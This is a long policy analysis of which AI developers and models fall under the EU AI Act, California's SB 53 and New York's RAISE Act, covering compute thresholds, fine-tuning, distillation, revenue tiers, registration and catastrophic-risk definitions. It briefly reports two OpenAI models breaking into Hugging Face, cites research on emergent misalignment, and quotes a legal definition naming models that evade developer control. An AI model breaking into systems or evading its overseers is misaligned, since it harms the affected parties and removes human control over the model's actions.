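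If the original is a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown, the modifier's 4×10^24 operations exceed the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^24, so the modifier becomes a provider. If the modifier then learned that the original took more than 1.2×10^25 operations, its contribution would be less than a third and the indicative test would no longer make it a provider. Most known models above the EU threshold took more than that. The state laws have no substitute figure. If they are read as counting the original model's compute, the modifier would be a frontier developer if the original took more than 9.6×10^25 operations, but the modifier has no way of checking this.

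### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a more capable model. The new model can gain much of the original's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a capable model may fall below a law's compute threshold.

An early print of New York's RAISE bill defined "frontier model" to include any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The distilled model had to be smaller than the original and have similar or equivalent capabilities, but it did not have to meet a compute threshold of its own.

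The clause would mainly have covered small models from companies already training very large ones, because the bill also set a $100 million threshold for a developer's total training costs. A start-up that cheaply distilled a rival's model would have been exempt.

Neither the New York text now in force nor California's SB 53 has a distillation clause. Both count the original training run and later modifications to a "preceding foundation model". A student model with its own weights is not obviously a modified version of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably does not count. A student trained with 10^25 operations would then fall outside the state laws, however capable its teacher was.

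The EU also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but counts the compute used to generate private training data. Suppose a teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and generates a trillion tokens of such data. At about two FLOP per parameter, this takes 2×10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 1.2×10^23. The total of 3.2×10^23 is about 3% of the EU threshold, and would be the same even if training the teacher had taken 10^27 FLOP.

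A provider that distils its own model may be treated differently, because the Commission could count the small distilled model and the large original as the same model. The guidelines don't explicitly say so, but they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, which is among the Commission's reasons for defining "model" broadly.

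Hacker and Holweg go further in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), arguing that a model distilled from one above a threshold should count as having the same capabilities unless there is evidence otherwise. This would address the problem more directly than adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but it would also require the Commission to find out which models were distilled from which others.

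### Criticism of the one-third rule

The main objection is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They also give the hypothetical example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. They argue that if the organisation did not become a provider, nobody would have to assess the modified model's risks, because the original provider had no part in the change.

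They were writing about the draft guidelines, but the one-third figure is also in the final version. Their alternative keeps that figure and adds a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the scan found such risks. They accept that fully testing every fine-tuned model would be too much for many smaller companies, and present the scan as a lighter burden.

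The Commission could already reach a similar result in an extreme case, because its underlying test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only a guide. However, a company cannot easily predict what the Commission will consider significant, whereas it can calculate a compute ratio in advance. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, criticises the lack of detail on this point.

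The think tank CERRE (2025) counts progress in fine-tuning and distillation among the reasons that compute may become a poor proxy for risk.

The relative test also allows very large modifications as models grow. If the largest models of 2026 took 1.3×10^27 operations, as in the LessWrong estimate, a modifier could add 4×10^26 without reaching a third. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used only slightly more than that for all of Grok-3. The same modifier would be a frontier developer in California and New York on either reading, so the state laws can be stricter than the EU's for very large modifications.

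Companies might also split a model's training between them. Under a second test in the draft, which Hacker and Holweg supported, a modifier would have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 operations for the first time. The final guidelines have no equivalent. If one company trains a model with 9×10^24 operations and a second adds 2×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, but the second company has used only 22% of the original compute. Under the indicative test the second company is not a provider, and the original developer did not train the model past the threshold.

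When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and described the test as mainly forward-looking. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a client note from July, gives the guidelines two publication dates, in April and July 2026. These dates are probably mistakes, because the note describes no change to the rule for modifiers, and in May the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave the date as July 18, 2025.

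### A real modifier: Cursor

At least one company has publicly described a modification far above the EU's indicative limit of one third of the original model's compute. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. It built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the original. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times the original compute, or nine times the EU's limit.

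Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company continued Kimi's general training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on software tasks designed to resemble its customers' work. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor started again from the same Kimi model. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute, more than five times the amount used to train the Kimi model.

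Cursor's figures are percentages, so the totals require an estimate. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, reports that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives the following totals:

| Model | Estimated total (FLOP) | Cursor's share (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 3×10^24 | None |
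| Composer 2 | 1.2×10^25 | 9×10^24 |
| Composer 2.5 | 2×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |

These numbers are rough. Cursor lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 as separate stages, so the token count may cover only part of Moonshot's training. If so, all three totals would be higher. Composer 2 is also close enough to 10^25 that a small error could change whether it falls above or below that figure.

If the estimates are about right, Cursor started with a model below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and trained it past that threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to train reused weights toward a model's total, so both Composer models could be presumed to be systemic-risk models in the EU. Neither would be a frontier model in California or New York, even if those states' laws are read to include inherited compute.

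Cursor might argue that a model specialised for coding is not general-purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines gave coding-only models as an example of ones too narrow to qualify. Hacker and Holweg disagreed, because people use code in finance, healthcare, defence and almost every other sector. The final guidelines count code as text and do not include coding in their examples of narrow tasks, so the argument for excluding coding models now looks weaker.

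Cursor's next model may also come under the state laws. Cursor said in its *Composer 2.5* announcement that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 would be 2×10^26, twice the state threshold. No compute carries over from an earlier model, but two companies are training the new one together. If only a developer's own compute counts, whether Cursor is a frontier developer could depend on how much of the compute a court decides Cursor used.

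## Which developers are covered once a model passes the compute threshold?

Anyone who trains a frontier model has some duties under the California and New York laws. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The EU has no revenue test, so a start-up with a systemic-risk model has the same basic duties as Google, although the AI Act lets smaller companies meet them in simpler ways.

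### Two tiers of developer

A developer below the revenue threshold is a frontier developer, and one above it is a large frontier developer.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
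| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel (California only) | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and pay fees (New York only) | No | Yes |

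The basic report contains very little about safety. Senator Wiener told a hearing that smaller companies would still have to disclose "basic high level safety details", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The closest items in the final text are the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

Enforcement is also weaker against smaller developers. In both states, the clause that lets the Attorney General seek civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed a critical safety incident would be breaking the law, but the Attorney General could not seek a penalty under that clause. California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, might offer another route. Safety staff at a smaller California developer can still sue over retaliation, whatever the company's revenue.

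### How the revenue test works

The test uses gross revenue, which is income before costs. A laboratory that takes in $600 million and spends $3 billion is therefore a large frontier developer. Neither state limits the test to revenue from AI or to sales within its borders. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and remain in the lower tier.

Affiliates are people or companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Their revenue counts too, so a large group cannot avoid the test by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. Neither law defines "control", so it is unclear whether an investor with 30% of the votes has it, though a majority shareholder clearly does. A draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball would define it as having 25% of the voting interests, the right to appoint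 most of the governing body, or any other controlling influence.

Revenue is counted over the preceding calendar year, whatever financial year the company uses. AI companies often announce "annualised" revenue instead. Peers explains in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that this is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A fast-growing company can pass $500 million on that measure long before it has earned $500 million in a calendar year.

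### Smaller providers in the EU

According to one of the AI Act's recitals, compliance should take account of a provider's size, and small and medium-sized enterprises should have simplified ways to comply. This may reduce the paperwork, but it does not remove the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A laboratory with 100 employees, no sales and billions of euros from investors could qualify, depending on who owned it.

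### Where the $500 million figure came from

The early July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted. The bill had no lower tier, so it covered developers either fully or not at all.

Later that month, Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, says this was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The figure came from Anthropic, which had suggested in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California adopted only the revenue criterion.

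The revenue threshold rose to $500 million in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments created the lower tier, so a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue moved from full duties to basic ones, and a developer with $50 million, which previously had no duties, became subject to the basic ones.

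New York originally used a threshold of $100 million in spending on training compute. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to value the compute for each model's final training run at average published cloud prices. It did not count accredited universities doing academic research as large developers.

That test would have overlapped heavily with the compute threshold. Performing 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 70 million chip-hours, at the speeds the European Commission assumes and with 40% utilisation. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so most developers just over the compute threshold would also have met the spending test. As chips became cheaper to use, more developers would have crossed the compute threshold without meeting the spending test.

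Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's wording, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Her stated aim, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), was a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the change, saying it would reduce the patchwork of state rules. These arguments support using the same test in both states, and they would apply equally if both used a spending test.

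The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the new test narrows the group of large developers. The amendment also added a lower tier to New York's law.

### Four kinds of developer

Suppose that four companies each train a model with 2×10^26 operations and offer it in California, New York and the EU.

| Developer | State tier | EU duties |
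|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales | Frontier developer | Full systemic-risk duties |
| Subsidiary with no sales, in a group with $400 billion in revenue | Large frontier developer | Full systemic-risk duties |
| Chinese company with $200 million in revenue that publishes its model's weights | Frontier developer | Full systemic-risk duties |
| Start-up whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million | Frontier developer in 2027, large from January 1, 2028 | Full systemic-risk duties |

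Anthropic itself was once close to the first case. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's profile, puts its annualised revenue at about $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. If revenue grew at a steady percentage each month, the 2024 total was a little under $400 million. (A straight-line increase would give about $540 million, so this is only a rough estimate.)

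If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been in the lower tier when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts that model above the states' compute threshold. Anthropic would not have had to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments, although it was already doing similar things voluntarily. The $100 million threshold that Anthropic itself proposed would have covered the company.

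Anthropic is now far above the revenue threshold. Its annualised revenue was already $1 billion at the start of 2025 and, according to the company, passed $47 billion in May 2026. A newer laboratory could still be in Anthropic's earlier position, especially if it plans years of research before selling anything.

Google DeepMind is one such subsidiary. Its parent company, Alphabet, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so DeepMind's own sales don't affect whether it is covered. The same rule would apply to a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model as an experiment.

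If a large group buys a small laboratory in June, the definition does not make clear whether the group's revenue from the previous year counts immediately. The words "together with its affiliates" suggest that it does, because the two companies become affiliates on the day of the purchase.

For Chinese companies that release open-weight models, compute has so far mattered more than revenue. Kimi K2.5, for example, probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train. If these companies pass the threshold, their tier will depend on who owns them. Alibaba's group revenue is well over $100 billion a year. DeepSeek shares a controlling owner with the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total. An American regulator would find that total hard to check, because neither DeepSeek nor the fund publishes full accounts.

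Dates matter most for the start-up. Suppose its monthly revenue rises by $5 million a month, from $20 million in January 2027 to $75 million in December. Its annualised revenue passes $500 million in June, but its actual revenue for the year does not pass that amount until December. A model released in October needs only a basic transparency report. A model released the following January also needs summaries of risk assessments, and the company must have a framework. The definition has no grace period, even though a company may take weeks to finalise its accounts.

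### Developers based elsewhere

New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Legislature, 2026), a limit that excludes very little. An Ohio company that sells access to its model nationwide deploys it in New York. If a few of a model's engineers work in Manhattan, the company has arguably developed it partly in the state. The clause does not specify who must operate the model, so a New York bank that runs downloaded weights could bring the model under the law even if the developer has no other connection to the state.

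California's law has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, without specifying where the training must take place, and Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may apply outside the state. However, California's courts generally presume that a statute does not govern conduct entirely outside California unless the legislature made clear that it should. A company that trained its model in Texas and did not make it available to users in California could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not apply, though few frontier developers are likely to give up the California market to do so.

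The EU rules cover any provider that places the model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Selling access through an online interface counts, and so does offering the weights as a free download. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. The state laws have no equivalent to this rule, which could make a company responsible for a model it did not train.

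The laws also differ on models that a company never releases. California treats a company as a frontier developer once it trains a frontier model, and New York's law covers a company that develops one in the state. Both states require large developers to report to them on risks from internal use. The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to unreleased models because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

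### Universities, research and open models

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. The university exemption does not cover commercial work, or universities in other states whose models operate in New York. The law also does not cover government agencies, because it defines "person" to include only nongovernmental bodies.

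California's SB 53 has no academic exemption. This has probably made little difference, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research on the scale of large developers. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

The EU excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The exclusion depends on the model's purpose, so a company's research model can qualify, and academic status does not exempt a university that offers a model for general use.

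The AI Act waives some documentation duties for open-source models if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence. The waiver does not apply to systemic-risk models. California and New York have no open-source exemption. Before California passed SB 53, three business groups asked legislators to specify that a developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the final law contains no such provision.

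### Is revenue a good test?

The main argument for the revenue test is that it spares small companies. Developers need specialist staff to write and update a framework and assess risks against it, and a company with thousands of employees can absorb that cost more easily than one with fifty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from the expert group Newsom convened, accepts that a revenue or headcount threshold may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage start-ups. Revenue is also fairly easy to measure, and a company knows its tier soon after the year ends.

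The revenue test only matters for companies that have already trained a frontier model. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models, which is true in general but doesn't apply to a company that already has one. A company that could pay for training that probably cost more than $100 million can presumably also afford a few people to write a framework.

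The case against the revenue test is that a developer's sales do not affect how dangerous its model is, for example whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against general thresholds based on company size, because they can miss small developers with influential and potentially risky models, such as DeepSeek, and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Legislators cited the same report's doubts about compute when they added the revenue test.

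The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same argument in September 2025, writing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Some of their largest members would benefit if the law put the same duties on smaller rivals, but that does not make the argument wrong. The Institute for Law & AI also prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, because it thinks they track risk better than thresholds based on the developer.

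The compute threshold already excludes most start-ups, so the revenue test probably exempts few companies today. Those few may include well-funded frontier laboratories, and the number of exempt companies will grow as training gets cheaper. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grows as fast as Anthropic did can also stay exempt for a time after its revenue passes the limit.

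Some federal proposals address this by looking at spending. According to PolicyRisk, a 2026 House bill, H.R. 9925, would count a frontier developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation as development spending. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act kept the $500 million revenue threshold, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

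The state laws leave a laboratory with $60 million in sales and a billion-dollar training budget in the lower tier, but H.R. 9925 would cover it. The bill would not cover a laboratory with the same budget and no sales, because a developer must meet both the sales and spending thresholds. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, meeting either threshold would be enough, so that laboratory would be covered, while start-ups that spend little on AI would still be exempt.

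## Who decides that a model or developer is covered?

In California, developers decide for themselves whether the frontier AI law covers them, and they don't have to tell the state what they decide. New York also leaves that judgement to developers, but large developers must file a statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have filed. In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission. The Commission can reject a provider's argument that its model should be exempt, and can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider hasn't notified it.

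### Notifying the Commission

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model can become a systemic-risk model without a Commission decision. It qualifies as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The EU procedure therefore also starts with self-assessment by the provider, which estimates its own compute. The heavier duties apply as soon as the model qualifies, even if the Commission does not know that it does.

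The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Under *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the requirement or when it becomes known that it will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them, in its guidelines, to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider that plans a run of 3×10^25 FLOP would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly months before release.

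Article 52 requires notice whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. But under the Commission's guidelines, only passing 10^25 FLOP or modifying a systemic-risk model heavily enough to become its provider triggers the duty, unless the Commission adopts further tests. A company that matched the world's best models with only 6×10^24 FLOP might therefore have a systemic-risk model in law but, on the Commission's reading, no duty to report it.

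### Contesting the classification

With its notice, a provider can send arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should support this with test results, or with forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

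The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities, so it rises as models improve. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Both points help providers of models just above 10^25 FLOP. The largest models of 2026 used about 100 times as much compute as a model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, if the LessWrong estimate is right.

Cursor's Composer 2, trained with an estimated 1.2×10^25 FLOP, may be in this position. If it is over the threshold, Cursor could argue that the model is well behind the leading models at everything except programming. Programming results close to the best would weaken that argument, because the guidelines don't specify how many kinds of task a model must excel at.

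A provider cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks that the provider must keep assessing, and the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce those risks.

If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime.

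| Event | Effect on the provider's systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Model passes 10^25 FLOP | They begin |
| Provider contests the classification | They continue |
| Commission rejects the arguments | They continue, and date from when the model qualified |
| Commission accepts the arguments | They end when the provider learns of the decision |
| Commission designates a model because of its capabilities or impact | They begin when the provider learns of the decision |
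| Commission designates a model that the provider should have notified | They date from when the model qualified |

A successful provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if its original information turns out to be substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

Article 52 provides no clear way for a model to stop being covered if it was among the most advanced when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Providers are supposed to present any arguments against coverage with the notification, and the Act's procedure for later reassessment applies only to models the Commission has designated because of their capabilities or impact.

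### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission must base its decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Several concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and performance on tests, including how autonomously it can act. The others are its impact on the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

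The Commission could therefore designate a very popular model that is not at the frontier. It can also amend the annex through a delegated act. Its research arm has studied some of the possible measures. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six studies from October 2025, including one on using safety benchmarks to evaluate systemic risk.

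The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and can fine the provider for that failure.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider can ask again six months after that ruling.

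### The EU list so far

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first list. As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published one, and no designation or contested classification seemed to be public. Providers may well have notified the Commission about models privately, because the Act does not require it to announce each notification.

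The AI Office seems to have its own view of which providers have systemic-risk models. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler adds that the office now expects companies to have checked the systemic-risk criteria themselves.

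### Self-classification in California

Under California's SB 53, a developer decides for itself whether it is covered by comparing its training compute and revenue with the law's thresholds. No agency confirms the result or keeps a register of covered companies.

Cal OES will know about some covered developers, because large frontier developers must send it confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public has to rely on what companies publish. A frontier AI framework that cites SB 53 is good evidence that its developer accepts the law applies. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell whether it isn't covered or is breaking the law. A dispute about coverage might get an official answer only if the Attorney General sued and a court ruled on it.

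### New York's disclosure statement

New York also leaves developers to work out whether they meet the definitions, but it requires the large ones to identify themselves. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even partly in the state, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of this requirement. The statement must include:

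- every name under which the developer does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its main owners
- three people whom the authorities can contact

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%, so it may have nobody to name if its shares are widely held.

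Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other information in the statement changes materially. A new investor with a 5% stake would probably count as a material change, so a private laboratory that frequently raises money may have to file much more often.

The law doesn't specifically require developers to list their models, training compute or revenue, but the statement must contain whatever information DIGIT requires, so the office could ask for them. DIGIT can also make rules. The New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives examples of further reporting that the office could require, including sending it frontier AI frameworks.

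A large developer may not operate without filing a statement, which makes the requirement something like a licence. But DIGIT has no legal grounds to turn away a developer that files a complete and accurate statement and pays its share, and it doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe.

DIGIT divides the full cost of administering the law among large frontier developers in "pro rata" shares. The law does not specify whether these shares are equal or proportional to something such as revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million. A seventh company would cut each share to about $860,000, so registered companies would have a reason to report a rival that had failed to file.

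After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, and can collect any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large frontier developer's revenue. The Attorney General's much higher penalties may also apply, because they cover failure to "transmit" a required document.

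The clause on fines applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines. This looks like a drafting error. Legislators presumably meant a frontier model from a large frontier developer, but a company contesting a fine could raise the missing definition.

### The portal and the first filings

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way. DIGIT is also new, and had just recruited a deputy director, a former compliance head at an AI security company, when *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) was published in September.

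Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that don't register. It also describes a new research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, which could give the office some of the technical expertise it needs.

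By early December, no list of filers and no new rules seemed to have appeared. The deadline is January 1, so the lack of a list doesn't suggest that companies are refusing to register.

Only large developers have to file, so New York's list will not include a developer with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue.

Illinois also requires an ownership statement and fees from large developers, and its yearly audit gives an outside auditor a chance to notice errors. But a company that wrongly decides the law doesn't cover it is unlikely to hire one.

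### What each system can catch

The systems give different results when a developer understates its compute, when a capable model is below the threshold, and when a developer doesn't yet know how large its training run will be.

| Case | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer understates its compute | Commission can demand records, test the model and designate it | Attorney General would have to discover it and sue | As in California, but a large developer's absence from the list is visible |
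| Capable model trained with 6×10^24 operations | Commission can designate it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer unsure whether training will pass the threshold | Must notify if this is reasonably likely | Nothing to file | Large developer must file once covered |

If a provider trains a model with 1.4×10^25 FLOP but reports only 9×10^24 to the EU, its figure is about 36% too low, which is outside the 30% margin the Commission allows. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the powers the AI Office gained in August, including demanding documents, evaluating models and ordering corrective measures. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

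The office still needs a reason to investigate. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively. If the EU learns of serious events from blog posts, it could also miss a false compute figure.

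In California, a developer that used 1.3×10^26 operations but recorded only 9.5×10^25 internally would not have to send the state a figure. Outside estimates based on test scores are too rough to prove the recorded figure wrong. Chip purchases, cloud computing bills or an employee's testimony would be better evidence. New York's investigators would need the same evidence, but journalists and rivals there could see that the company was missing from the list and ask why.

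The laws differ most clearly on the capable model trained with 6×10^24 operations. The Commission could designate it under Annex XIII, for example after the scientific panel flagged its test results, but the state laws would not cover it. New York's rulemaking power probably doesn't change this, because courts would be unlikely to let DIGIT replace a threshold that legislators wrote into the statute.

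A developer might also start a run of 9×10^25 operations with the option to extend it to 1.2×10^26. Having that option probably doesn't show that it "intends to use" that much compute, in the words of the state definitions, but the company becomes a frontier developer when it decides to extend the run. If it is large, New York requires a disclosure statement from that point, with no grace period, so a cautious company would file before deciding. In the EU, a provider in the same position around 10^25 FLOP would have two weeks to notify once it could foresee that the model was reasonably likely to pass that threshold.

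### Predictability and reach

Self-classification lets companies work out their duties from two numbers, compute and revenue, without waiting for an official decision. Predictability was also a concern in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

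Designation makes the EU system harder to predict. A start-up with a model well below 10^25 FLOP can't rule out that the Commission will designate it, especially if the product becomes popular. But its systemic-risk duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, so failing to predict the designation would not put it in breach. The larger problem may be planning, since a company that budgeted for basic documentation could suddenly need a full risk-assessment programme.

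The same rule limits what designation can achieve. By the time the Commission notices a capable small model and gathers evidence about it, the model may have been available for months. If the developer has published the weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the Commission decides. Designation is still a useful backstop, because in California and New York legislators would have to change the threshold to cover such a model.

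Who decides coverage makes little difference to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because their largest models are far above the EU threshold and their revenue is far above $500 million. It matters more for newer laboratories and for companies that get strong results from little compute, for example by distilling larger models.

California could make coverage easier to check without giving an agency the power to designate models. In its yearly review of the definitions, the Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A public list like New York's would show which companies accept that they are covered. To check whether an unlisted company is covered, outsiders would still need reliable figures for its compute and, for the heavier duties, its revenue.

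## Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic?

The California and New York laws cover disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The EU sets no minimum number of casualties. Its rules also cover harms that kill nobody, such as a campaign to manipulate voters, if they stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely.

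California and New York use the term *catastrophic risk*, while the EU uses *systemic risk*. Each term determines what a developer's risk assessments must cover. Separate definitions determine which events a developer must report.

### The state definition

The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has five parts, and a risk must meet all of them:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
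- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is at least 51 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

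The law doesn't set a probability threshold for "foreseeable" or "material", so a developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has to judge for itself whether that risk is material. The law also covers storage, so the risk that someone will steal poorly protected weights and use them to make a weapon can count.

Deaths and serious injuries presumably count together toward the threshold of more than 50, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would pass it. The law does not define "serious injury". Property can be intangible, which would normally include assets such as trade secrets.

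A single incident can cause harm over a long period. If someone released a virus on one day and people died of it for a year, the release would presumably be the incident.

The listed crimes include murder, assault, extortion and theft (including theft by false pretense), but not arson or kidnapping. A model cannot be guilty of a crime, so the test is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed one of these crimes.

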